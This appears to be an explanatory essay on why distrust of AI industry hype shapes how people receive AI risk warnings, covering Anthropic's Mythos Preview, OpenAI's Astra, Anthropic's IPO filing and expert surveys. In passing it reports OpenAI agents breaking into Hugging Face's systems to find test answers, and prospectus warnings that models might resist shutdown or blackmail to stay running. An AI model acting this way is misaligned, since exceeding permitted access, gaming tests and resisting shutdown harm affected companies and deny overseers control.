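# How distrust of AI hype affects the way people receive warnings about AI risk

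## Why a warning about AI is often also a claim about its power

Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, academics, campaigners, politicians and artificial intelligence (AI) companies have issued many risk warnings, which are public statements that AI may cause serious harm, anything from lost jobs or cyberattacks to human extinction. Some of the most prominent come from frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. These companies sell the kind of system they warn about, sometimes in the same document. According to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models are too powerful*, Anthropic listed "existential risks to humanity" among the risk factors in the prospectus for its stock-market flotation. Companies write a prospectus to sell shares, but they must also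 disclose in it what could go wrong.

Many people think the industry exaggerates what AI can do, and they may hear a warning as another boast and discount it. Researchers have seldom tested this directly, so most of the evidence comes from studies of related questions, such as how much people trust AI companies or how they respond to other kinds of false alarms.

### One warning in three statements

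On April 7, 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview, which it had trained but did not plan to release to the general public. Under Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Apple, Google, Microsoft and other large organisations would use the model to find and repair flaws in important software. The announcement contains a warning, which comes apart into three statements:

1. *The system can do X.* Anthropic wrote that AI models can now find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled humans. Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.
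2. *X could cause harm.* Such abilities would soon spread, possibly to people with no commitment to using them safely, and the fallout for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe".
3. *Something should be done.* Companies, researchers and governments should help defenders get ahead of attackers, and "we need to act now".

The first of these is a capability claim, a statement about what an AI system can do or soon will do. On its own, it would pass for advertising. Anthropic did advertise the same model this way on a page about the project, where it called Mythos Preview "our most capable yet for coding and agentic tasks" (agentic tasks are those in which a model takes many steps on its own) and attributed the model's strength in cybersecurity to that broader ability. It also said that after participants' free credits ran out, the model would cost $25 per million tokens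 (word fragments) of input and $125 per million tokens of output.

A warning about AI can resemble an advertisement without anyone intending it, because the same ability can be both dangerous and useful. Anthropic's Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine remotely. It also found a flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated testing tools had hit five million times without catching the problem. Both examples could impress someone who fears hackers as well as someone who buys security software. Anthropic made the connection openly, arguing that the abilities that make models dangerous in the wrong hands also make them invaluable for fixing flaws.

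OpenAI made its two kinds of statement on different days. In OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated August 7, the company said it could not rule out that its forthcoming model Astra had "critical" cyber capabilities. By September 1, in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), it had decided that Astra did meet that threshold: with the right tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI launched the model two days later. The launch text, as quoted in Fox Business' *OpenAI unveils GPT-6 Astra with major advances in AI capabilities*, described Astra as "state-of-the-art" on cybersecurity, along with software engineering, science and professional work. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended a briefing for reporters with the words "Welcome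 to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means a system that could do any intellectual task a human can.)

The two texts do differ. On September 1 OpenAI also told future customers that it had delayed parts of Astra's development, that it would restrict the strongest cyber features, and that its safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. Advertisers don't usually volunteer such information. But both texts contain the capability claim, and a reader who has learned to discount it in the launch text has some reason to discount it in the warning.

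Other warnings do not imply that the technology is powerful. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (Sharma, 2024) discusses "Impossible AI", systems that vendors sell for tasks no system could perform, such as identifying criminality from a person's photograph. The danger is that police forces and employers will rely on a machine that doesn't work, so anyone giving the warning must first state that the system cannot do what its vendor claims. Some cases are mixed. When OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a test of their hacking ability, the incident was evidence both of their skill and of a failure to control it. Warnings therefore overlap with advertising when they concern AI that works, and especially AI that works extremely well.

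### Hype and criti-hype

Hype means claims about a technology that go beyond what the evidence supports. *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (2024), a paper on exaggeration among AI researchers, defines it similarly, as any performance claim, capability narrative or system description that lacks empirical or rigorous theoretical support. Under either definition, an astonishing claim backed by good, reproducible tests isn't hype, and a claim that is hype when it is made can still turn out to be true.

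Other writers use "hype" differently. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) quotes the philosopher Placani, who speaks of "the misrepresentation and overinflation of AI capabilities and performance", which suggests that a claim has to be wrong as well as unsupported to count as hype. In *Ask Me Anything*, a study of how ChatGPT became a sensation, Bareis (2026) treats hype as a social process in which prominent people present an exaggerated future and journalists and users spread it further. In his account, the people who start it are mostly indifferent to whether what they say is true, rather than lying, which fits the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit.

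Bareis also lists talk of apocalypse among the building blocks of the chatbot hype, alongside quasi-religious promises about the technology. *Cutting Through the AI Hype* (Coyne, 2026) likewise counts predictions of human extinction as hype, along with predictions that AI will cure cancer. This usage captures something real about how such claims circulate, but it blurs the differences between the people who make them. Bareis's sample of prominent commentators includes company heads such as Sam Altman of OpenAI, but also Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two computer scientists whose fears about AI are worth assessing on their merits. Defining every extreme warning as hype lets people dismiss them all without looking at the evidence.

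Looking at the evidence is easier for some claims than for others. The maintainers of OpenBSD could check the flaw that Anthropic reported, and they have patched it. At the other end are the promises that Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, calls "deep hype", visions of a transformed civilisation set so far ahead, and in such vague terms, that almost no one can verify them now. Ordinary hype runs into disappointment fairly soon. Deep hype can hold attention and investment for much longer, because the date of reckoning keeps its distance. His subject is what the industry promises, but a warning about the distant future has the same problem, and a listener who has grown tired of promises that nobody can check may be no more patient with threats of the same kind. (That a forecast is hard to check does not, of course, make it false.)

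Critics can spread hype too. Lee Vinsel, who teaches science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" in a 2021 essay, *You're Doing It Wrong: Notes on Criticism and Technology Hype*. It means criticism that condemns a technology while accepting and spreading inflated claims about it. Sharma gives the example of Senator Jeff Merkley of Oregon, who worried that governments could use emotion-recognition software to pick out dissidents in a crowd with great accuracy. Sharma thinks the software cannot recognise emotions at all, and sees two problems with Merkley's argument. Lawmakers might ban the software at protests but leave employers free to use it in hiring, where it does harm because it fails. The argument also supports the manufacturers' sales pitch by assuming that the software works. Using an earlier writer's terms, Sharma asks campaigners to focus on "actual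 agonies" and leave "wishful worries" alone.

Criti-hype differs from the marketing charge, though the two are easy to confuse. The marketing charge is the accusation that AI companies warn of danger to make their products look powerful, as in the headline of Vice's item on Vinsel's essay, *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*. That charge is about a company's motive, whereas a critic with good intentions and nothing to sell can still be guilty of criti-hype. Criti-hype also requires an inflated claim, so the label doesn't fit a critic who objects to something a system can actually do. The label can therefore go out of date. A campaigner who announced in 2021 that AI was finding serious flaws in every major operating system would have been spreading hype, but the same statement in 2026 is accurate if Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview is right.

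### Two kinds of sceptic

The word "sceptic" covers people who distrust AI companies for different reasons. Some think AI is weak and its makers exaggerate, while others think AI is powerful, or soon will be, and distrust the people in charge of it.

*Weighing in on AI Hype and Risk*, by Stiefel, summarises an essay by the journalist Casey Newton called *The phony comforts of AI skepticism*. According to Stiefel, Newton contrasted outside critics who believe that "AI is fake and sucks" with people closer to the work who believe that "AI is real and dangerous", and sided with the latter. Stiefel objects that many of the critics Newton had in mind believe both. They think language models often get things wrong, which makes the models dangerous when the public uses them without knowing this. A person's scepticism can also depend on which harm is under discussion. Stiefel himself takes AI-driven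 misinformation seriously but wants journalists to treat claims about hypothetical future dangers with more suspicion, especially when the speaker stands to benefit.

The difference matters because each kind of skeptic objects to a different one of the three statements. Someone who thinks AI is weak will reject the first. If Mythos Preview can't really find all those flaws, there is no wave of AI-assisted attacks to fear and no reason for urgent action. Someone who thinks AI is strong but distrusts its makers may accept the first two statements and object only to the third, or to who gets to carry it out. Such a reader could object to Anthropic's claim in the Glasswing announcement that the United States and its allies must keep a decisive lead in AI. That policy may be sound strategy, but it would also suit an American AI company.

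For this second group, distrust can add to the alarm. Tom's Hardware, relaying a report by Axios, describes employees of frontier developers who fear that their executives will choose profit over safety and have lost touch with how severe the risks are. Some people in the same report want the companies to stop development immediately. These employees believe that AI works, but they trust the companies less than many outsiders do and are more frightened.

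People who already believe in the technology and people who think it is mostly show may react in opposite ways to the same new evidence. A more impressive demonstration should worry the first group, while the second may see a slicker advertisement. A survey that finds widespread distrust of AI companies therefore can't show, by itself, whether people are ignoring the companies' warnings.

### Four judgments that people call "concern"

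People are similarly unclear about what a warning is supposed to change. When they say the public is or isn't "concerned" about AI, they may be referring to any of four judgments: that the person giving the warning is sincere, that the danger is real, that it deserves priority over other problems, or that government should adopt some policy about it.

Talk of hype most obviously casts doubt on whether a warning is sincere, but a speaker can benefit from a warning and still believe it. New Lines Magazine's *AI Hype and Panic Are Two Sides of the Same Coin* considers Elon Musk and Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, both of whom had spoken of an AI apocalypse. A cynic, the article suggests, might say that the alarm kept their names in the press and improved their image as futurists, but they might also believe their own warnings.

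A warning can be true or false whether or not the speaker is sincere. If a company exaggerated its fear of cyberattacks to win customers, the flaws in the software would still be there, and a sensible network administrator who thought the announcement was mostly marketing would install the patches anyway.

People can also believe a warning without making it a priority. A voter may be sure that criminals will use AI to break into hospitals and still care more about rent. People can support a policy on a problem they seldom think about, particularly if the policy requires nothing of them. They can also accept that a danger might be real and still oppose new rules. Tom's Hardware reports that Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, said "we have to shut the labs down" if their models prove unsafe, but also called the current fears a distraction and no argument for regulation.

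Support for regulating AI is less closely tied to belief in its power than it seems. Sharma, who thinks some AI products could never work, wants more regulation of them. He proposes that the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection agency, treat products that claim to do the impossible as deceptive. Someone who agreed with him might dismiss every company warning about superhuman machines and still vote for strict AI laws. That person's distrust of hype would make the warnings unpersuasive but leave their support for regulation unchanged or even increase it.

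Distrust could affect these judgments in three ways. Listeners may suspect the motive, because a company that attracts customers and investors by seeming powerful has a reason to warn of danger whether or not it is afraid. They may doubt the evidence, because often the developer built the model, ran the tests and chose which results to publish. And they may remember past alarms, such as OpenAI's decision in 2019 to hold back the full version of its text generator GPT-2, and expect the new danger to be as small as they think the old one was.

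## Whether AI companies gain by warning, and what that makes a warning worth

A listener who suspects a company's motives still has to decide how far to discount its warning. Probability theory offers a rule for this, known as Bayes' rule, which is easiest to use with odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(warning if danger) ÷ P(warning if no danger)

The prior odds are what the listener believed before the warning, and the posterior odds are what they ought to believe after it. The two probabilities (P) are how likely the speaker would be to give this warning if the danger were real, and how likely if it weren't.

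Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a new AI model could cause a catastrophe, which means odds of 1 to 9. They hear a warning from a source who would warn 90% of the time if the model were dangerous and 20% of the time if it were safe. Dividing 90 by 20 gives 4.5, and multiplying the prior odds by 4.5 gives odds of 1 to 2. The listener should now put the chance of catastrophe at about 33%. (These percentages are only illustrations. Nobody has measured the real ones.)

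Now suppose the source sells AI, and the listener suspects it would warn 80% of the time even if the model were safe. The ratio drops to 90 divided by 80, or 1.125. The odds become 1 to 8, so the chance of catastrophe is about 11%.

If a listener decides that a company would have warned of catastrophe whether or not the danger was real, the warning gives them almost no evidence either way. Concluding that there is nothing to fear would be a mistake. The listener should return to roughly what they believed before the warning and look for better evidence.

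A warning should lower a listener's belief in the danger only if the speaker is more likely to warn when there is no danger than when there is. A company could fit this description. It might keep quiet about a truly dangerous model for fear of government intervention, and exaggerate the danger of a mediocre one to seem ahead of its rivals. If it would warn 40% of the time when the danger was real and 80% of the time when it wasn't, a listener who had put the chance of danger at 10% should lower it to about 5% after a warning. But anyone who believes this about a company should also worry more when it doesn't warn, and few of the people who dismiss AI warnings seem to reason that way.

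Distrust can also lower belief in a risk by undoing the effect of an earlier warning. If someone's estimate of the risk rose from 10% to 33% after a company's warning, and they then learned that the company warns whether or not the danger is real, their estimate should fall sharply, to 11%, which is about where it started.

How much a warning is worth depends heavily on how likely AI companies are to warn of dangers that don't exist. Critics have described three ways a company could benefit from such a warning. It might make the product look powerful, draw attention away from harms the product already causes, or help the company shape the law in its favour.

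### Selling power

Michael Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, argues in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) that a warning about AI can be "*both* alarmist and advertising", because it makes the technology sound powerful. He jokes that if AI can wipe out civilisation, it can surely handle some of your work emails. In his view, AI is extraordinarily expensive to build, its business model is still speculative, and the investment will pay off only if people adopt the technology in nearly every part of their lives. Companies that want to be the most valuable in history need to sell the most powerful technology in history, and it is hard to think of anything more powerful than a machine that could cause human extinction. Serazio doesn't accuse anyone of lying. He thinks the warnings help to sell AI whether or not the people giving them intend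 it.

The writer Richard Seymour makes a similar charge in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), and he too grants that the employees who talk about extinction believe what they say. His main objection is to the theory behind the fear. He argues that a language model has no more internal goals than a thermostat. In his view, researchers speak of a model's goals because this helps them predict what it will do, and the extinction story then treats those goals as real causes that can produce further goals, such as avoiding being switched off. Whether the danger is imaginary, as he argues, is a separate question from whether anyone profits by describing it. His argument is also less decisive than it looks, because whether an AI agent "really" has a goal makes little difference to a company it attacks. When OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another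 AI company, in July 2026, they were looking for the answers to their test, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*.

There is some direct evidence that companies use danger to promote themselves. *New Anthropic Ad Implies AI Could Kill Us All* (Landymore, 2026) describes a July 2026 commercial that included a warning about AI and presented Anthropic as asking the "hard questions" about it. Talking about danger may also help companies recruit. *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (CityNews, 2026) reports that Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher on an OpenAI advisory council, thinks doomsday arguments are "sci-fi" and tempt the companies because they attract certain kinds of employee.

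Evidence that the warnings bring in investment is weaker. The New Republic's *Someone Should Maybe Do Something About the AI Apocalypse, Right?* asserts that the industry keeps telling people AI could kill them because this "excites investors", and points out that companies have often raised enormous sums shortly after an ominous statement. But AI companies have also raised such sums after other kinds of statements, and the computer scientist Yann LeCun, who says he isn't worried about extinction, runs an AI company worth $3 billion.

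That detail comes from the blogger Scott Alexander, who has written the fullest reply to all three charges. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), he calls them "clearly false", partly because he thinks a company would have to be very foolish to try such a strategy. The economics blogger Noah Smith had made the same point at greater length in *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen* (2026). Smith imagines a door-to-door salesman offering a microwave oven that cooks perfectly, leaves its owner permanently unable to work, and has a 2 to 25% chance of destroying the human race. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, have given roughly those odds for AI.

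Alex Kantrowitz argues in his newsletter Big Technology that if the warnings are marketing, they are "a massive failure". AI is already unpopular in the United States, and politicians have responded to the latest warnings by calling for hearings and for pauses in data centre construction. The companies need to grow quickly to justify their valuations, so a pause would hurt their revenue and their plans to sell shares.

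Smith and Kantrowitz are right that the warnings put many people off, but a statement that alarms voters might still impress a fund manager. Smith's salesman is talking to a householder whom the microwave will put out of work. An employer who hopes to buy software that does the work of a whole department might be interested in the same pitch. The best place to look for this effect is in what a company tells its investors, and there has been plenty of such material since Anthropic went public.

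### What Anthropic told investors

Reuters and other news organisations saw a draft of Anthropic's prospectus in September 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) reports that 80 of the draft's 261 pages dealt with risks and fewer than 50 with business metrics. The version Anthropic later filed publicly had 93 pages on risks out of 335. SpaceX, which owns an AI developer, had spent 38 pages on risks when it listed in June.

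Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes the passage on existential risks, which concerns advanced AI systems without enough safeguards, especially if people misused or weaponised them or let them act with a high degree of autonomy. Anthropic also warned that AI might advance beyond the company's ability to evaluate new models and make them safe. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* adds that the models might resist shutdown or use blackmail to keep themselves running.

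Companies must make these disclosures, so investors can learn less from them than the number of pages suggests. Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, told CBS News that long lists of risks are common. Shareholders can sue a company for leaving out a danger, while including an unnecessary paragraph does it almost no harm. Lawyers would therefore include many of these warnings whether or not anyone at the company was frightened, so under the updating rule they count for less.

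In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who takes the possibility of extinction seriously, closely examined the form Anthropic filed to register its shares for sale. He found that the company mentioned existential risk only briefly, treated keeping models under control mostly as a routine engineering problem, and tried to sound as much as possible like a normal company. He thought it was playing the danger down "quite a lot". A company that believed talk of extinction helped sell shares would surely have emphasized the risk.

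But Anthropic did use the danger in a letter to prospective shareholders. The founders wrote that anything as powerful as AI "can be used for ill as well as good", and said the company exists largely to secure the benefits and avoid the dangers. The Boston 25 News report concludes that enormous risk combined with enormous potential is, in some ways, Anthropic's main selling point, and notes that the company courts business customers by stressing how careful it is. If that is right, the warnings mostly advertise trustworthiness, and a bank choosing between two AI suppliers may well prefer the more careful one.

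Anthropic priced its IPO at $83 a share on November 18, 2026, above its announced range of $70 to $78, and increased the number of shares on offer from 825 million to about 980 million, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). It raised $81.3 billion, a record, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The first trade the next day, at $111.50, valued the company at around $2 trillion.

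Months of warnings, many of them from Anthropic's own staff, didn't frighten investors away, but that doesn't mean the warnings attracted them. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) gives the company's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 as $33.2 billion, against $2.5 billion a year earlier, and growth like that would attract investors to a company that had never warned about extinction. Kantrowitz had thought that the warnings might hurt the prospects of both Anthropic and OpenAI. There is little sign of that for Anthropic. His prediction fits OpenAI better, since the Los Angeles Times reported that Altman had signalled the company would not go ahead with its own listing while safety risks were mounting.

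### Distracting from present harms

Nicolas Kayser-Bril, a journalist at the research and campaign group AlgorithmWatch, focuses more on politics than on sales. *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) begins with the American tobacco executives who met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953 and decided to respond to evidence that smoking was harmful by continuing to ask for more research. Other industries copied them. He argues that AI executives have found a new method, talking about enormous future harms to make present ones look small.

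Kayser-Bril dates the change to the spring of 2023, when European politicians were negotiating the AI Act, the European Union's main law on the technology, and were concerned with problems such as discrimination and deepfakes. In March some executives, including Elon Musk, signed an open letter calling for a moratorium on more powerful models, which he says none of them observed. In September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the language of a second letter, signed by the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. Moments later she praised the voluntary rules that AI companies drew up in the United States, and within months she was pushing to weaken much of the Act.

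This shows that the talk changed and that von der Leyen then favoured a weaker law, but not that one caused the other, since an industry that wanted a weaker law had other ways to ask for one. Kayser-Bril himself doubts that the executives met in secret to agree on a plan. He thinks it more likely that they noticed how well the story worked and kept telling it. That is plausible, but an outsider would find it almost impossible to tell apart from sincere concern.

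If the charge is right, pressure on the companies' existing business should ease when they talk about extinction. In 2026 it seems to have increased. The calls for data-centre pauses that Kantrowitz described threaten the companies' current operations, and Anthropic had to list public opposition to data centres, over land, water and electricity, as a business risk in its prospectus. Fear about AI's future gave politicians another reason to act on existing complaints about data centres. The strategy may have worked in Brussels in 2023 and failed in Washington in 2026. If so, a company that was still talking about extinction purely as a distraction had good reason to stop.

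### Shaping the law

Regulatory capture is when firms shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage. Alexander thinks it is the most popular explanation for the companies' warnings. The reasoning is that if AI is too dangerous for most people to build, the government might let only a few large companies build it. The investor David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, has accused Anthropic of this. In Kayser-Bril's version, executives exaggerate the danger so they can claim that only they know how to control it.

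Anthropic does try to influence legislation. Zeteo's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* describes a draft bill the company was promoting, which would let regulators block a model that threatened to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The article objects that these thresholds are far too high, which would make the bill lenient towards Anthropic. The usual complaint about regulatory capture is instead that large firms want *strict* rules because their smaller rivals can't afford to comply with them. The thresholds don't show whether a bill like this would shut out competitors, which depends on who would have to pay for the tests and how much they would cost.

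Alexander replies that in October 2013 Amodei was already discussing the risk that superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) might destroy humanity. He did so in a long debate about strategy with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn of it. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed yet, and Amodei had no job in technology. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he told the podcast *80,000 Hours* that he hoped the organisations building AI could be brought to cooperate on safety. Alexander also quotes a New Yorker account of Page Hedley, a lawyer whom Amodei hired that year. Hedley suggested to OpenAI's executives that AI developers might form a coalition and eventually work with an international body similar to NATO. According to Hedley, Greg Brockman kept returning to how the company could raise more money and win.

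So the wish for a coordinated slowdown is older than Anthropic, and at least one of Amodei's colleagues thought it wouldn't help the business. That makes it hard to argue that Amodei invented the fear to protect a company he hadn't yet founded. This defence is weaker for OpenAI. Altman's talk of "A.I. that attacks us", which Smith quotes, comes from 2016, the year after OpenAI's founding, and Seymour points out in Jacobin that fear of AI was part of the justification for starting OpenAI as a competitor to DeepMind. OpenAI's founders may still have been sincere, since someone who thinks AI is dangerous can easily conclude that they should control it themselves, and grow rich as a result.

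The thirteen years of worry in Alexander's history are good evidence of sincerity, but they also mean that one more general warning from the same speaker gives the listener very little new information. Someone who feared superintelligence in 2013, when chatbots could barely hold a conversation, would very likely be warning about it in 2026 whatever the current models were like. That makes the lower half of the fraction large for reasons unrelated to money. A more specific claim is more informative. In September 2026 Amodei made one that he had not been making since 2013, when he said that within six to twelve months AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that could take over the entire internet.

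### People with less to sell

If the companies' warnings are nearly worthless as evidence, a listener can still ask people who have less to gain. Take the person whom a suspect company has moved from 10% to 11%. If they then hear the same warning from someone with no stake, who would give it 90% of the time if the danger were real and 20% if not, they should go to 36%. Nearly all of that rise comes from the independent source. (It also has to be independent in the sense of having looked into the matter. An academic who is only repeating what a company announced adds nothing.)

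Alexander argues that experts outside the companies are just as concerned as those inside. His main evidence is a survey by AI Impacts, a research group that has polled AI researchers four times since 2016. It held the latest round in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the paper, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in 2023 at five leading conferences or in one leading journal. It received 2,052 replies (about 10%) and analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake.

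The best-known question is how likely future advances in AI are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. In the 2023 survey, the same question produced a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

Alexander reports that over half of the 1,580 researchers gave at least a 10% chance of such an outcome. He is nearly right. Of the 1,489 people who answered one of three versions of the question, 51% gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least a 25% chance. He adds that 72% wanted AI safety research to get more priority. He describes the sample as mostly academics with no company affiliation. If so, very few of them stood to gain from making a company's chatbot sound powerful.

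The survey doesn't support Alexander's stronger claim, that outsiders are *just as* concerned as insiders. AI Impacts thinks its sample probably under-represents researchers at frontier developers, because those companies now publish less at the conferences it drew on. That helps Alexander in one respect, since company staff can't be responsible for the result. But comparing the two groups would take a good number of people from each.

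The numbers also call for caution because nine in ten of those invited didn't reply, and the ones who did may have been unusually interested in the subject. *Public Event* put a version of the same question to people arriving at a Harvard event on AI and existential risk, and reports a mean of 50.5%, which it attributes partly to the kind of person who chooses to attend. Answers also vary with the wording of the question. Researchers in the AI Impacts survey gave 2042 as the year by which machines would have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2098 when the question was about automating every occupation. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to the framing of the extinction question in the 2023 round. The survey's organiser replies to such criticisms in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, arguing that misunderstandings have led people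 to underrate the method.

Kantrowitz makes a more basic objection in Big Technology. He argues that nobody can calculate the chance that AI will kill humanity, and that putting a percentage on a guess only makes it look like mathematics. He is right that 10% shouldn't be treated as a measurement. But his objection doesn't weaken the answer to the charge that warnings are marketing, which depends on whether people with nothing to sell share the fear. Evidently many do, and a more recent survey points the same way. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that over half of the researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI.

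Alexander also names individuals. Hinton and Bengio, who shared computer science's highest award with LeCun in 2018, both turned to campaigning in 2023. Alexander writes that neither belonged to a major AI company, which became true of Hinton only when he left Google. Paul Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 to found a nonprofit that studies how to make AI systems do what their developers intend. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that Christiano said in September 2026 there was now a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

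People outside the companies have interests too. Kantrowitz observes that whistleblowers can get podcast appearances, book deals and jobs with campaign groups, although he doesn't think this invalidates what they say. Some insiders acknowledge their own interests. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, published interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. One of them, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her salary. Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports this, along with Palisade's admission that the group is unrepresentative. Palisade found the interviewees through its contacts, and those who agreed were mostly people with something to say.

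### What the companies have given up

A company can also make its warning more believable by giving something up. This is a costly signal, an act that convinces people because someone insincere would lose too much by doing it. Any company can say it is worried, but a company that didn't believe its product was dangerous would be much less likely to cancel it while it was profitable, so cancelling it shrinks the lower half of the fraction. Daniel Kokotajlo sent a signal of this kind when he left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, which by Alexander's account could have cost him $2 million in shares. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, probably gave up more.

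Amodei's essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on September 12, 2026, is a good test of the idea. He urged the whole industry to slow down so that safety research could catch up. In a passage that Moran quotes, he wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could "greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong". Company heads don't usually publish such things two months before selling shares. But the essay by itself committed Anthropic to little. The company agreed to let outside evaluators work inside it. Otherwise, according to Mowshowitz, who discusses the prospectus on thezvi, it will slow down only if its competitors do too. A firm that is already near the front might be quite comfortable with a slowdown that applies to everyone.

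That condition has a reasonable defence, since less careful companies might overtake Anthropic if it stopped alone. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for both OpenAI and Google DeepMind and puts the chance of extinction at about one in two, isn't persuaded. According to Smartmania, he thinks the companies exaggerate how much this is a coordination problem and could stop unilaterally.

OpenAI has come closer to taking a real financial loss. Having already delayed Astra, it held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, at the end of September 2026, following what the Los Angeles Times called a poor showing in safety evaluations. A finished model earns nothing while it is held back, and customers can go elsewhere in the meantime. When Anthropic filed its prospectus a few weeks later, Mowshowitz thought Anthropic clearly had the best model on the market and would keep that position at least until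 OpenAI's next release.

This is much better evidence than an essay, but it doesn't prove that OpenAI fears a catastrophe. OpenAI might have made the same choice out of ordinary caution, since a model that fails safety tests may also be a bad product. Few businesses want an agent that ignores its instructions, and after the break-in at Hugging Face, another incident could have brought lawsuits and new laws. But the decision does make it hard to believe that OpenAI invented the safety problems for publicity, because a company that only wanted to look powerful could have announced the danger and released the model anyway.

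Restricting Mythos Preview cost Anthropic less, because the organisations in Project Glasswing would still pay to use the model once their free credits ran out. In The Straits Times' *AI's doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*, Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson notes that Anthropic announced the restriction with a slick video while preparing to go public, and that OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2 had mostly made people curious about what OpenAI was building. She also suggests that admitting a product's faults can make a seller more persuasive. Psychologists have tested this effect in experiments on speakers who argue against their own interest. A company that withholds a model therefore gets some publicity in return, and the strength of the signal depends on how much the company still loses after counting that benefit.

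Spending is another possible measure. Anthropic's draft prospectus described safety work as "resource-intensive" and its returns as unclear but, according to Hindustan Times, gave no figure for its cost. Earlier in September, the company had said that safety work used about 6% of the computing power for its AI research in a sample week in July. That figure leaves out salaries, and some safety work may need little computing. Still, 6% is a small share for a company that tells the public the danger from AI may be existential.

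On the day of the IPO, Amodei went further than he had in September. In a message quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, he wrote that Anthropic would "pace the training and deployment of AI systems" for as long as it took to be confident that they were safe, and would not bend to business or political pressure. He said nothing there about waiting for competitors. The founders can keep this promise because they jointly hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes, so the new shareholders can't overrule them. But The Tech Portal also reports that Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within twelve months. With those bills, a long pause would be extremely expensive, so Anthropic is less likely to pause, but its warnings would be very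 convincing if it did.

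## Warnings that rest on the developer's own tests

Someone who believes that Anthropic sincerely fears its own models still has to decide whether the fear is justified, because a company can mislead itself as well as others. For many warnings, the answer depends on the company's own tests, since the danger exists only if the model can do what the company claims.

### How doubt about ability becomes doubt about danger

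When a harm requires a capability, its probability is the product of two others:

P(harm) = P(capability) × P(harm given capability)

Imagine a hospital administrator who hears that a new AI model can break into most hospital networks. She thinks there is a 60% chance that this is true and, if it is, a 20% chance that criminals will use such a model to shut down her hospital in the coming year. The risk is 20% of 60%, or 12%. She then reads that AI companies habitually exaggerate, and halves her belief in the capability to 30%. The risk drops to 6%, although she has learned nothing new about criminals or about her hospital's defences. If she concluded that no model could do it, the risk would be zero, however terrible the attack would have been. (The numbers are invented.)

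To explain why people should worry, anyone who gives a warning based on a developer's own tests has to describe what the AI system can do, but listeners who are tired of hype are inclined to disbelieve that kind of description.

The administrator may well have been wrong to halve her estimate. Under the updating rule, if she considers a claim worthless, she should only return to the estimate she held before hearing it, which might already have been 50%.

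The formula also assumes that a system without the capability is harmless. The full version has another term:

P(harm) = P(capability) × P(harm given capability) + P(no capability) × P(harm given no capability)

Poor performance adds almost no risk of cyberattacks, because a model that can't hack is of little use to a hacker, but it may account for most of the danger when a model helps diagnose patients.

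### Harm from machines that don't work

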